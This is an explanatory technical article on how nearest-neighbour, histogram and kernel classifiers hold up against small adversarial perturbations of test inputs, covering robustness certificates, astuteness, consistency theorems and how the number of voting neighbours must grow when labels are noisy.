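# Nearest-neighbour classifiers under adversarial perturbation, and what sample compression does for their robustness

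## What is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and when is it robust?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input according to the labels of the most similar examples it has stored. Given a scanned digit, it compares the scan with every stored digit, finds the closest few, and returns the most common label among them. Training consists only of storing the examples. It is apparently the earliest learning algorithm, and *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* traces it to a 1951 technical report by Fix and Hodges. Most of the theory since then concerns accuracy. Robustness to tampered inputs is a much newer question, and the results on accuracy do not automatically extend to it.

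### The rule and its regions

The training set consists of n inputs with their labels. To label a new input x, the k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) outputs the majority label among the k training inputs closest to x. 1-NN therefore outputs the label of the closest training input. With two classes, an odd k rules out ties. The distance can be any metric, meaning a symmetric, non-negative function d that obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. The arguments below rely almost entirely on this inequality.

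A 1-NN classifier gives each location the label of the closest training point. For example, a training set in the plane might have positive points at A = (0, 0) and C = (0, 4), and a negative point at B = (5, 0). Under ordinary straight-line distance, the plane divides into three regions, the Voronoi cells of A, B and C, each made up of the locations closest to that point. The border between the cells of A and B is part of the vertical line through (2.5, 0), the border between A and C is horizontal at height 2, and the border between B and C slants. All three meet at (2.5, 2). Since A and C are both positive, crossing the border between them doesn't change the prediction. The other two borders form the decision boundary, which runs straight up to (2.5, 2) and then to the upper right. For n training points, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) observe in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*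 that each cell is a convex polyhedron with at most n − 1 linear constraints, and that the prediction is constant inside it.

The same input can have different labels, as when two patients with identical measurements have different diagnoses. Let eta(x) be the probability that an example at input x has the positive label. If eta(x) = 0.7, about three in ten examples at x are negative, so no classifier can label every example at x correctly. The most accurate possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts positive where eta(x) is at least 1/2 and negative elsewhere. Computing it requires knowing eta, which nobody does in practice. Statisticians call a learning rule consistent when its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the training set grows.

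### What the adversary may do

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, assume an adversary who knows the type of classifier, all of its training data and every parameter, but cannot influence training. The adversary can only move a legitimate test input x to some x' within distance r, hoping that the classifier will give it a different label. Their example is a slightly defaced stop sign that an autonomous car mistakes for a yield sign. Corrupting the training set is a different problem, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, explicitly distinguish the two.

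The meaning of r depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of the coordinate changes. The maximum-coordinate norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. In the plane, the adversary can move x anywhere in a disc around it under the Euclidean norm, and anywhere in a square around it under the maximum-coordinate norm. If there are D coordinates and none changes by more than e, the Euclidean size of the change is at most e times the square root of D. So a guarantee at Euclidean radius R also covers maximum-coordinate changes up to R divided by the square root of D.

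For images, converting between norms changes the radius a lot, so a radius means little unless its norm is given. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) test classifiers on handwritten digits of 784 pixels and let the adversary change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The matching Euclidean radius is √784 × 0.3 = 8.4. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they allow 8/255 per coordinate, or a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

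The robustness radius of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If it is 2, no attack can change the label with a perturbation smaller than 2. Wang and colleagues note that only a constant classifier has a robustness radius of at least some fixed r > 0 at every possible input, because any other classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary. They therefore measure robustness only on inputs from the data distribution.

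That fix is not enough, because a useless sign reader that outputs "stop" for every sign still has a perfect robustness score.

Astuteness fixes this by also requiring the correct label. The astuteness of a classifier at radius r is the share of examples (x, y) for which it outputs the true label y at x and at every point within r of x. As Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) point out in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, astuteness at radius 0 is accuracy. It cannot increase as r grows. Suppose half of all examples are positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" has astuteness 0.5 at every radius, since it mislabels the negative half even without perturbation. A classifier with accuracy 0.95 and astuteness 0.6 at a given radius scores higher at that radius. If 70% of examples were positive, the constant classifier would score higher, with astuteness 0.7. That ranking is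 appropriate because the constant classifier gets credit only for the examples it labels correctly.

Learning theorists often measure failures instead, using the robust loss, which is 1 if some allowed perturbation of x receives a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. Montasser and colleagues call the average of this loss over the distribution the "robust risk". When the allowed perturbations are all those of size up to r, the robust risk is 1 minus the astuteness.

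How high astuteness can go depends on the data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a distribution r-separated if differently labelled points are always more than 2r apart. The factor of 2 is there because the adversary can push a positive example by r towards a negative one, and on another day push the negative one by r towards the positive. If the two started within 2r of each other in the plane, they could land on the same spot, and no classifier can give that spot both labels. Beyond 2r the two neighbourhoods never meet, and a classifier with astuteness 1 exists. The term applies to samples too. In the three-point example the closest pair with opposite labels is A and B, 5 apart, so that sample is r-separated for every r below 2.5. (The literature is not uniform here: Wang and colleagues use "r-separated" for points more than r apart.)

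### A certificate from the triangle inequality

Running attacks on test data does not establish astuteness, because when one attack fails, another might still succeed. Certifying an input requires a proof that no perturbation succeeds. For 1-NN, this proof takes a few lines, and the argument below is from Hagai and Weiss.

Let p be the nearest training point of the predicted class, at distance a from x, and let the nearest training point of any other class be at distance b. Now move x to x', a distance t away. By the triangle inequality,

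d(x', p) ≤ d(x, p) + t = a + t.

For any training point q of another class, the same inequality gives d(x, q) ≤ t + d(x', q), and therefore

d(x', q) ≥ d(x, q) − t ≥ b − t.

If t is smaller than (b − a)/2, then a + t is smaller than b − t, so p is still closer to x' than any point of another class and the prediction doesn't change. If the predicted class is also the true one, the example counts towards astuteness at every radius below (b − a)/2.

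In the planar example, the input (1, 0) is at distance a = 1 from A and b = 4 from B, so its certified radius is 1.5. After any move shorter than 1.5, A is less than 2.5 away and B is more than 2.5 away. This radius is exact here because the decision boundary passes through (2.5, 0), which is 1.5 from the input.

The bound (b − a)/2 is not always exact. The input (−1, 0) is at distance 1 from A and 6 from B, so the bound certifies a radius of 2.5, but the boundary is 3.5 away. The proof allows for a move that goes directly away from p and directly towards q at once, and such a move exists in Euclidean space only when x lies on the segment between them. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the exact Euclidean distance from x to the plane halfway between two points, which is (b² − a²)/(2s), where s is the distance between the points. Since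 s is at most a + b, this distance is never less than (b − a)/2, and the two are equal exactly when x lies on the segment. With many training points, finding the true radius requires solving an optimisation problem, so the easily computed bound is still useful.

The quickly computed bound is looser but applies more widely. Voráček and Hein prove it for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so the inputs don't need coordinates. The adversary's moves and the classifier's neighbours must be measured with the same distance, or one needs a conversion like the one between norms above. The underlying idea is older. Half the difference between the distances to the two classes is a 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that it changes by at most t when the input moves by t. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) listed 1-NN among the special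 cases of a theory of large-margin classification with Lipschitz functions.

For a training point itself, a = 0, so the certified radius is b/2. On an r-separated sample, 1-NN therefore withstands every perturbation of its training points up to r. Hagai and Weiss emphasize this result, with some reason, since neural networks often fail even on perturbed training images. But the guarantee covers only points whose labels the classifier has stored, and users care about new inputs.

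For larger k, a similar argument works but gives a more conservative guarantee. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, the k nearest neighbours, and therefore their vote, stay the same under any perturbation smaller than half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th neighbour distances. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) states a version for distances learned from data, which includes a factor for how fast those distances can change; the factor is 1 for Euclidean distance. The guarantee is conservative because the vote can easily stay the same when the neighbours change. Suppose k = 3, the third neighbour is at distance 1.30 and the fourth at 1.32. The certificate is 0.01, even if the nearest hundred points all have the same label.

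### Two ways to fail

The difference b − a can be small because x is far from the training points that share its label, or because those points are close to points with another label. A condition from Chaudhuri's talk *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* covers both. Let x0 be a training point with the label that the Bayes classifier gives to x, h the distance from x to x0, and s the distance from x0 to the nearest training point with another label. If s > 2r + 2h, then 1-NN has robustness radius at least r at x. This follows from the certificate, because a is at most h and b is at least s − h, so the certified radius is at least s/2 − h. For the input (1, 0), with A as x0, this bound is again 5/2 − 1 = 1.5.

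A small s means that differently labelled training points lie close together. In the planar example, adding a negative example at (2.2, 0) reduces the distance from the input (1, 0) to the nearest negative point from 4 to 1.2. The input still gets its positive label from A, but its robustness radius drops from 1.5 to 0.1. A single mislabelled example can cause such a drop. With many of them, the decision boundary becomes convoluted, as Yang and colleagues illustrate, and few inputs are far from it. Where eta lies strictly between 0 and 1, close pairs with different labels occur even without labelling mistakes, and collecting more data only brings them closer together.

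A large h means that the test input lies far from the training data. Suppose two training points with opposite labels are 14 apart, so that each keeps its label under any perturbation smaller than 7. A test input at distance 10 from one and 10.2 from the other has a certified radius of 0.1, and the exact formula gives only 0.14. Both values are small because the test input is almost equally far from the two training points, even though those points are well separated.

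An input far from the data can still be far from the decision boundary. In the original three-point example, (1, −50) and (1, 0) are both 1.5 from the boundary, although the certificate for (1, −50) has shrunk to about 0.07. Far from the data, though, there is no longer any assurance that the boundary is in a sensible place.

More data can fix this second failure, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) calculates how much is enough. Suppose all inputs lie in a cube of side 1 with D coordinates, and some classifier is perfectly robust up to a margin m in the maximum-coordinate norm. Opposite classes are then at least 2m apart. A training point within m of a test input must have the right label, so a is at most m, b is at least 2m, and 1-NN is safe up to m/2. To ensure that nearly every test input has such a neighbour, we can divide the cube into boxes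 of side at most m. If the training set has 37 times as many points as there are boxes, a test input lands in a box with no training point at most 1% of the time on average, so 1-NN has an average robust accuracy of at least 99%.

For m = 0.1, that is 3,700 training points in two dimensions and 370 billion in ten. Data that occupy only a small part of the cube need far fewer, since empty boxes need no points, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

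More sophisticated learning algorithms don't avoid it there either. Prach and Lampert construct problems in which every coordinate but the last is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of these coordinates. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign also equals the label. A classifier that uses only this sign is perfectly accurate, but an adversary can erase the sign with a tiny perturbation. To be robust, a classifier must therefore know the label for each combination of the other coordinates. For a training set of 1,000 examples, the construction uses 17 coordinates, so the first 16 have 65,536 possible combinations, of which the sample covers at most 1,000. Any learning algorithm has to guess on the rest, and its robust accuracy averages less than 51% across these problems, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each of them.

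## Does a rule that grows accurate with more data also grow robust?

With enough data, the k-nearest-neighbour rule can get arbitrarily close to the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. Statisticians proved this in stages between 1951 and 1977, ending with theorems that placed almost no restrictions on the data. These proofs cover only unperturbed inputs, however, and some rules with the same guarantee of accuracy never become robust, even on data where a perfectly robust classifier exists. The k-nearest-neighbour rule does become robust as well as accurate with more data, provided that differently labelled points are well separated.

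### Accuracy in the limit

In *Discriminatory Analysis*, Fix and Hodges (1951) studied how to decide which of two populations an observation z came from. A statistician who knows the two probability densities f and g can do no better than to choose the first population when f(z)/g(z) exceeds some constant c. (With c = 1 and equally common classes, this is the Bayes classifier.) Fix and Hodges asked what to do when f and g are unknown and the statistician has only a sample from each population. They called a procedure consistent if the probability that it classifies z the same way as the ratio rule approaches 1 as the samples grow. This is stronger than requiring the same error rates in the limit, since two people who each decide by tossing a fair coin have identical error rates but agree only half the time.

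Their first idea was to estimate each density at z by counting the sample points in a small region around it. Too small a region contains too few points for a reliable count, while too large a region averages over places where the density is different. So they also proposed choosing a number k and expanding the region around z until it contains k points from the two samples combined. The procedure then compares the fraction of each sample that falls inside the region. For samples of equal size and c = 1, this is the majority vote of k-NN.

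Fix and Hodges proved that, under mild continuity conditions, this procedure is consistent if k grows without limit while its share of the n training points shrinks to zero. The growing k makes the vote reliable, and the shrinking share brings the voting points closer to z. If k is the square root of n, for example, the nearest 100 points vote when n = 10,000 (1% of the data), and the nearest 1,000 vote when n = 1,000,000 (0.1%).

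1-NN doesn't meet the requirement that k grow, and Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, worked out what this costs. Suppose first that eta has the same value p at every input. The test example is positive with probability p and so, independently, is its nearest training example. 1-NN errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

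The Bayes classifier always predicts the more common label, so its error R* is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The error of 1-NN is 2R*(1 − R*). If p = 0.7, the Bayes classifier misclassifies 30% of examples and 1-NN misclassifies 42%, no matter how large the training set is.

When eta varies, the nearest training point eventually lies so close to x that eta is almost the same at both. (Most of the work in a full proof goes into this step.) Let e(x) be the error of the Bayes classifier at x, which is the smaller of eta(x) and 1 − eta(x). The error of 1-NN at x then tends to 2e(x)(1 − e(x)). Since the average of e(x) is R*, averaging over all inputs gives

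2R*(1 − R*) − 2V,

where V is the variance of e(x) from input to input. The limiting error is therefore at most 2R*(1 − R*), and it is lower whenever some inputs are harder than others. If half of all inputs have a certain label and eta is 0.8 at the other half, R* is 0.1 and the bound is 0.18, but 1-NN errs on only 16% of examples. Wang and colleagues quote the bound as if it were the limit itself, which is right only when e(x) is constant.

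*This Week's Citation Classic* (Cover, 1982) puts the result more simply. The error is at most twice that of the Bayes classifier, so in a sense the nearest neighbour holds half the classification information in an infinite sample. The original proof needed conditions on the distribution. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed them. In the special case that matters below, the input fully determines the label, so R* = 0 and the error of 1-NN also tends to 0.

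Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, treated k-NN as one of many rules that predict by a weighted vote. To label x, such a rule gives every training point a weight that may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. The weights sum to 1, and the rule predicts the label with more total weight. In k-NN, the k nearest points each have weight 1/k and all others have weight 0.

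Stone proved that a rule of this kind is consistent for every distribution if its weights satisfy three conditions. First, the largest weight must tend to 0 on average, so that no single training point keeps a substantial weight. Second, the vote must be local, meaning that for any distance a > 0, the total weight on points farther than a from x tends to 0 on average. Third, no group of inputs may have influence far out of proportion to how common it is. Formally, for any non-negative score assigned to the inputs, the expected weighted average of the training scores must be at most a constant multiple of the true average score, with the same constant for every choice of score.

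For k-NN, the largest weight is 1/k, so k must grow, and the vote becomes local if k/n tends to 0. The condition on influence holds automatically in Euclidean space because, ties aside, the number of other points that can have a given training point among their k nearest is at most k times a constant that depends on the dimension. *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (Devroye and Gyorfi, 1994) credits Stone with first pointing out that an estimator could succeed in this way for all distributions. The two requirements on k are also necessary, and *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) calls them precision (k grows) and locality (k/n shrinks).

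### What accuracy leaves open

Consistency concerns the label of a random test input. A region where inputs never fall does not affect accuracy, so a rule can label it in any way and remain consistent. Fix and Hodges explicitly allowed exceptions on a set of points with total probability zero. But an adversary can move an input to a point where no data fall, and the classical theorems guarantee nothing about the label the rule assigns there.

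Misclassifying a small region that does contain some data can also lower astuteness far more than accuracy. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and all labelled positive, and that a classifier always predicts "positive". Its astuteness is 1 at every radius. Flipping its prediction on ten intervals of length 0.0001, centred at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, lowers accuracy only to 0.999. But every input is then within 0.05 of a flipped interval, so astuteness at radius 0.05 falls to 0.

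Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore defined a robust counterpart of consistency in their 2020 paper. A learning rule is r-consistent if, given enough data, its astuteness almost certainly comes within any chosen error of the best astuteness any classifier could have at radius r. The rule's own astuteness is measured at a slightly smaller radius, r − γ, where γ can be any positive number below r. This allowance is needed because, when two classes are only just 2r apart, a perfectly astute classifier has to place its boundary exactly halfway between them, and a finite sample locates the halfway point only approximately.

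The best achievable astuteness is 1 for an r-separated distribution. If the classes overlap, it is harder to find, and the classifier that attains it, called r-optimal, may differ from the Bayes classifier.

### Locality wherever the adversary can go

Stone's locality condition concerns the weights at the test input X. An adversary can choose any x' near X, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require the vote to be local at all of these points at once. Let W(x', b) be the total weight that the rule, when it labels x', gives to training points farther than b from x'. Their condition is that for any distances 0 < a < b,

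E[ sup W(x', b) over all x' within a of X ] → 0 as n grows.

The supremum (sup) is the worst value the adversary can find, and the expectation E averages over random test inputs and training sets. Stone's version has no supremum, because x' is always X itself.

On an r-separated distribution this condition alone makes a weighted vote r-consistent. To see why, take a positive test input x and let the adversary move it to x', a distance of at most r − γ. Any negative training point q is more than 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality

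d(x', q) ≥ d(x, q) − d(x, x') > 2r − (r − γ) = r + γ.

All the negative votes at x' therefore come from points farther than r away. With enough data, the condition with a = r − γ and b = r makes the worst far-away weight tiny on average, say 0.01. That weight can then reach 1/2 in at most 2% of cases, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.01. In the remaining 98%, positive points hold more than half the weight at every location within the adversary's reach, so the label cannot change. The same argument applies to negative inputs. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's own proof is longer and covers the data with small balls, but it relies on the same inequality.

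Stone's other two conditions are unnecessary here. In general, a rule needs votes from many training points to average out noise, because nearby points can have different labels. In an r-separated distribution, all training points close to x have the same label as x, so one vote is enough.

For k-NN, the uniform condition holds when k/n tends to 0 and the input space is totally bounded, meaning that finitely many balls of any given size can cover it. The proof covers nearly all of the distribution with finitely many small balls of positive probability. The number of training points in each ball grows in proportion to n, so every ball eventually contains more than k of them. When the adversary moves x to x', the distance from x' to any training point in the ball containing x is at most the length of the move plus the ball's diameter. Since that ball contains more than k training points, the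 k nearest neighbours of x' are also within this distance.

For example, suppose the positive inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1/4) and the negative inputs over (1/2, 1], with half of the data in each class. There are 10,000 training points, and k = 100. Intervals of length 0.02 cover both classes, and each holds at least 2% of the data. That is at least 200 training points on average, so every interval almost certainly contains more than 100. If a positive input moves by up to 0.1, more than 100 positive training points are still within 0.12 of it. The nearest negative point is more than 0.15 away, so all 100 votes are positive.

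Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that k-NN is r-consistent on every r-separated distribution if k/n tends to 0, even if k stays fixed, as in 1-NN. This doesn't carry over to overlapping classes, where a single neighbour can have the wrong label however close it is.

The result does not specify how many training points are needed. The proof applies only once every small ball contains enough of them, and the number of balls can grow exponentially with the dimension, like the number of boxes in Prach and Lampert's argument.

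### Accurate rules that stay fragile

A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells and gives each cell the majority label of the training points inside it. The version that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study starts with one cube around all the data and repeatedly splits any cube with more than k_n points into equal cubes of half the side length, until no such cube remains. Cells without training points get the label "negative". If k_n grows while k_n/n tends to 0, this rule is consistent, just like k-NN.

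On the two classes from the last example, the algorithm first splits [0, 1] at 1/2 and then splits the left half at 1/4. One of the resulting cells, [1/4, 1/2), never contains any data, so the algorithm never splits it, and it stays negative however large the training set grows. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but an adversary with radius 0.1 can move any positive input between 0.15 and 0.25 past 0.25, which flips its predicted label. These inputs make up 40% of the positive class and 20% of all data, so astuteness at radius 0.1 is 0.8. The gap between the classes is 0.25, so the distribution is 0.1-separated and the best possible astuteness is 1.

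Changing the default label would only change which inputs are vulnerable. If empty cells were positive, the adversary could flip the negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, and astuteness would be 0.9. 1-NN needs no default because every location has a nearest training point. On this data, its boundary is halfway between the largest positive and the smallest negative training input, and it approaches 0.375 as the sample grows. A positive input moved from 0.24 to 0.34 would still be classified as positive.

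Kernel classifiers don't have empty cells, but they can fail in another way. They give every training point a weight that depends on its distance from x divided by a bandwidth, and the bandwidth shrinks as the training set grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's counterexample has 10% of the data at −1 with negative labels and 90% at 1 with positive labels, and its kernel treats all distances above 0.2 alike. With a small bandwidth the rule labels both locations correctly, but at −0.7 every training point has the same weight, so the positive majority wins and astuteness at radius 0.3 is at most 0.9. (For this to work, the cap of 0.2 must apply before the division by the bandwidth. The printed formula applies it afterwards, which turns the rule into little more than a majority vote over the entire training set.)

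The cap causes the failure. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel, exp(−(distance/bandwidth)²), and a bandwidth of 0.5, a training point at −1 has about 70,000 times the weight of one at 1 when the rule labels −0.7, so the nine-to-one majority on the far side makes no difference. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that kernel rules are r-consistent on r-separated distributions if the bandwidth tends to 0 and the kernel decays fast enough that K(cu)/K(u) tends to 0 as u grows, for every c > 1, where K(u) is the kernel's value at distance u. The Gaussian satisfies this, but a kernel that falls off like a power of the distance does not. They leave open exactly which kernels work.

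To see whether these limits matter at finite sample sizes, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri trained 1-NN and a histogram on the half-moon dataset, an artificial problem with two interlocking crescents in the plane. In the noiseless version the crescents are 0.1-separated under the maximum-coordinate norm, and the adversary could change each coordinate by up to 0.1. They computed the closest successful perturbation exactly for both classifiers, so their astuteness figures don't depend on how clever an attack was. As the training set grew, the astuteness of 1-NN approached 1, while that of the histogram approached about 0.5. (They also ran a noisy version, in which they first pruned the training set.)

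The histogram does worse here than on the line, where it kept an astuteness of 0.8, and collecting more data can make it less robust. Without noise, the crescents are thin curves surrounded by empty space. As more data arrive, the cells along the curves become smaller, and the empty cells, which are labelled negative by default, get closer to the data. Eventually a perturbation can move almost every positive input into an empty cell and change its label. A negative input moved into an empty cell keeps its label, so only the negative half of the data is still classified robustly, which matches the observed astuteness of 0.5.

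Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri take their results to indicate that adversarial examples for non-parametric classifiers are due mostly to the training algorithm, more than to classes being close together or a shortage of data. The histogram's failure is good evidence that an algorithm can be at fault, since 1-NN succeeds on the same data. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations, because the theorem assumes separated classes and an unlimited sample, and the experiment has only two dimensions, where a modest training set fills the space around the data. In Prach and Lampert's high-dimensional problems, every learning algorithm fails for lack of data, even though the classes are separated.

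## How many neighbours must vote when labels are noisy?

When classes are well separated, 1-NN becomes robust with enough data. When labels are noisy, the number of neighbours, k, has to grow with the training set size, n. Wang and colleagues proved that growth in proportion to √(n log n) is enough in any fixed dimension, but this makes k too large for practical use. Counting the possible sets of neighbours shows that any growth faster than log n is enough, provided k/n still tends to 0, though growth in proportion to log n is too slow.

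### Why a fixed k fails

Suppose eta is 0.9 at every input. The Bayes classifier then always predicts "positive", so its astuteness is 0.9 at every radius. 5-NN is almost as accurate. The probability that most of the five neighbours are negative is 0.00856, so 5-NN errs on 10.7% of examples, against 10% for the Bayes classifier. But an adversary can search every location within r of the test input for one where most of the five neighbours are negative, and more training data gives the adversary more sets of neighbours to try.

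Wang and colleagues proved this formally. Suppose that the inputs have a probability density, and that eta is continuous around x and lies strictly between 0 and 1 there. Then for any fixed k, the robustness radius of k-NN at x tends to 0 in probability as the training set grows. That is, for any ε > 0, the chance that k-NN withstands all perturbations of x up to size ε tends to 0.

The proof places m small, disjoint balls within distance ε of x, each with a positive probability of containing data. With enough data, every ball contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of a ball's centre then all lie inside that ball, so no two centres share a neighbour, and their votes are independent once the training inputs are fixed. Let q > 0 be a lower bound on the probability that a centre's vote is negative. The probability that no centre gets a negative label is at most (1 − q)^m,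 which is small when m is large. The same argument applies to positive labels. So the centres within ε of x almost certainly include both a positive and a negative one, and one of these has a different label from the prediction at x.

The density ensures room for as many balls as the proof requires. The argument could not start if, for instance, all the data were at a single point.

With eta = 0.9 and k = 1, q is 0.1, and 44 balls give a 99% chance of a negative label near x, since 0.9^44 is just under 0.01. For k = 5, q is 0.00856 and it takes 536 balls. (Wang and colleagues' own proof uses the cruder event that all k labels are negative. For k = 5 this has probability 0.00001 and would take about 460,000 balls, but the limit is the same.)

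If the inputs lie on a line, we can also count training points. Any k consecutive training points are the k nearest neighbours of the location halfway between the first and the last of them. We can therefore divide the training points within the adversary's reach into groups of k, each with its own vote. For eta = 0.9, a 99% chance of at least one negative majority takes the following numbers:

| k | Chance of a negative majority | Groups | Training points within reach |
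|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.00856 | 536 | 2,680 |
| 11 | 0.000296 | about 15,600 | about 171,000 |
| 21 | 0.00000135 | about 3.4 million | about 71 million |

Overlapping groups give the adversary more chances, so the failure would need fewer training points. A larger k greatly delays the failure but does not prevent it. The failure does not show in accuracy, because 5-NN still labels 89.3% of unperturbed examples correctly as its astuteness falls to 0.

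The theorem doesn't apply where eta is exactly 0 or 1, so a fixed k can still work for well-separated classes. In high dimensions, the failure may also appear only with a large training set, because it depends on how many training points lie close to x, and there may be very few.

### Robust interiors

To show that a larger k solves the problem, Wang and colleagues first describe the inputs where k-NN should be robust. Around any location x', take the smallest ball that contains a share p of the data distribution. If p is slightly larger than k/n, this ball almost certainly contains the k nearest neighbours of x'. An input x belongs to the positive robust interior if, for every x' within r of x, eta is above 1/2 + Δ throughout the ball around x'. The negative robust interior is defined the same way, with eta below 1/2 − Δ. Wherever the adversary moves x within distance r, the neighbours that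 vote then almost certainly come from a region where eta favours the same label by at least Δ. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) had used similar interiors in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* to study accuracy without an adversary.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and eta(x) = x, so labels are noisiest near 1/2. Take r = 0.05, Δ = 0.1 and p = 0.1. Away from the ends of the interval, a ball with 10% of the data has radius 0.05. For x to be in the positive interior, eta must stay above 0.6 even after the adversary moves x by 0.05 and the farthest neighbour lies another 0.05 away, so x must be at least 0.7. By symmetry, the negative interior is the inputs up to 0.3, so the two interiors contain 60% of the data. The Bayes classifier, whose boundary is at 1/2, is robust at radius 0.05 on 90% of the data. As p and Δ shrink, the interiors grow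 towards this 90%.

Wang and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if k is at least a constant times √(d n log n)/Δ, where d is the number of coordinates, then with high probability k-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at every input in the two interiors. For the smallest such k, k/n still tends to 0 as n grows, even if Δ shrinks slowly. Under suitable continuity conditions, the region where k-NN is robust therefore approaches the region where the Bayes classifier is robust.

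The proof relies on uniform convergence. At one fixed location, the share of positive votes is close to its expected value once k is moderately large. But the adversary picks the location after seeing the training labels, so the share must be close to its expected value at every location at once. Wang and colleagues show that when k is large enough, the average label is close to its expected value in every ball that contains k training points.

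MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so √(d n log n) is about 22,700, or over a third of the training set. This leaves out the constant and the division by Δ. With Δ = 0.1, k would have to be about 227,000, more than the number of training images. Even without Δ, k falls below 1% of the data only at around 150 million training points. Wang and colleagues concede that such a k is too high to use, so they proposed 1-NN on a pruned training set instead. They left open whether k has to grow so fast.

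### Counting the neighbour sets

It does not. The following derivation isn't in their paper, but it uses only standard tools.

Once the training inputs are fixed, the labels are independent, and each is positive with probability eta at its input. The adversary can choose among infinitely many locations, but the prediction depends only on the set of k neighbours, and there are finitely many such sets. On a line with n = 1,000 and k = 100, the neighbours are always 100 consecutive training points, so only 901 sets are possible, compared with about 6 × 10^139 ways to choose any 100 of the 1,000 points.

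In d dimensions, ignoring ties, the k nearest neighbours of a location are the training points inside some ball centred on it. A classical result shows that balls can pick out at most about n^(d+1) different subsets of n points.

Now take one of these sets, and suppose that eta is at least 1/2 + Δ at all k of its points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random variables, the probability that at least half of the labels are negative is at most exp(−2kΔ²). The probability that this happens in any of the sets is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, and so at most

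n^(d+1) · exp(−2kΔ²).

This is no more than δ if

k ≥ [(d + 1) log n + log(1/δ)] / (2Δ²),

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, k-NN then predicts "positive" at every location whose k nearest neighbours all have eta of at least 1/2 + Δ. In the positive robust interior, this includes every location within the adversary's reach. The negative case is symmetric, at the cost of another δ. So k of order d log n/Δ² is enough, and the factor √n disappears.

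In the plane, with n = 60,000, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives k = 1,881, about 3% of the data. The expression √(d n log n)/Δ gives about 11,500, even without its constant. With a hundred times as much data, the formula gives only 2,572, while the expression gives about 137,000.

Wang and colleagues' own proof supports the smaller k. Its last step is a quadratic inequality in √(k/n), which holds once √(k/n) exceeds a threshold of order √(d log n/n)/Δ. The published theorem requires k/n itself to exceed a threshold of this order, which is sufficient because k/n is smaller than its square root, but much stronger than necessary. Squaring the threshold for √(k/n) and multiplying by n again gives a threshold for k of order d log n/Δ².

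Published error bounds for k-NN regression give a similar k. Jiang (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, bounds the error of a k-NN average at all inputs simultaneously. Part of the bound comes from neighbours where the true function differs from its value at x, and the rest comes from noise. For labels of 0 and 1, the noise term is √((d log n + log(2/δ))/k), which falls below Δ when k exceeds (d log n + log(2/δ))/Δ², roughly twice the number from the derivation.

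Jiang's proof also counts neighbour sets using the planes halfway between pairs of training points, but it seems to count n planes where there are n(n − 1)/2. Correcting this would increase the d log n term by a factor of about two at most. *Conditional independence testing via weighted partial copulas and nearest neighbors* (2020) contains another uniform bound for nearest-neighbour estimates, with a noise term of the same order, √(d log n/k).

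These agreements are about how k grows, and the constants can be much worse. Jiang's theorem also requires a minimum k. For n = 60,000 points in the plane and δ = 0.1, that minimum is about 77,000, which is more than n, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Why log n votes are too few

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri settled the question of growth in their 2021 paper, for a slightly different notion of robustness. They replace the fixed radius with a region around each input that depends on its distance from inputs where the Bayes classifier predicts the other label. A location x' belongs to the region of x if the distance from x' to x is less than κ times the distance from x' to the nearest such input, for some κ below 1. Inputs with eta exactly 1/2 count as belonging to the other side. When eta(x) = x and κ = 1/2, the input 0.3 must keep its label when moved right by up to about 0.067, but the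 input 0.45, which is closer to the boundary, only when moved by up to about 0.017. They call a rule neighbourhood consistent if its astuteness, measured on these regions, approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier for every κ below 1.

They prove that k-NN is neighbourhood consistent if k/n tends to 0 and k/log n tends to infinity. Like the derivation above, their proof fixes the training inputs, bounds the number of neighbour sets by a power of n, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each set. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta had also assumed that k/log n tends to infinity when they showed that the accuracy of k-NN converges almost surely in a broad class of metric spaces.

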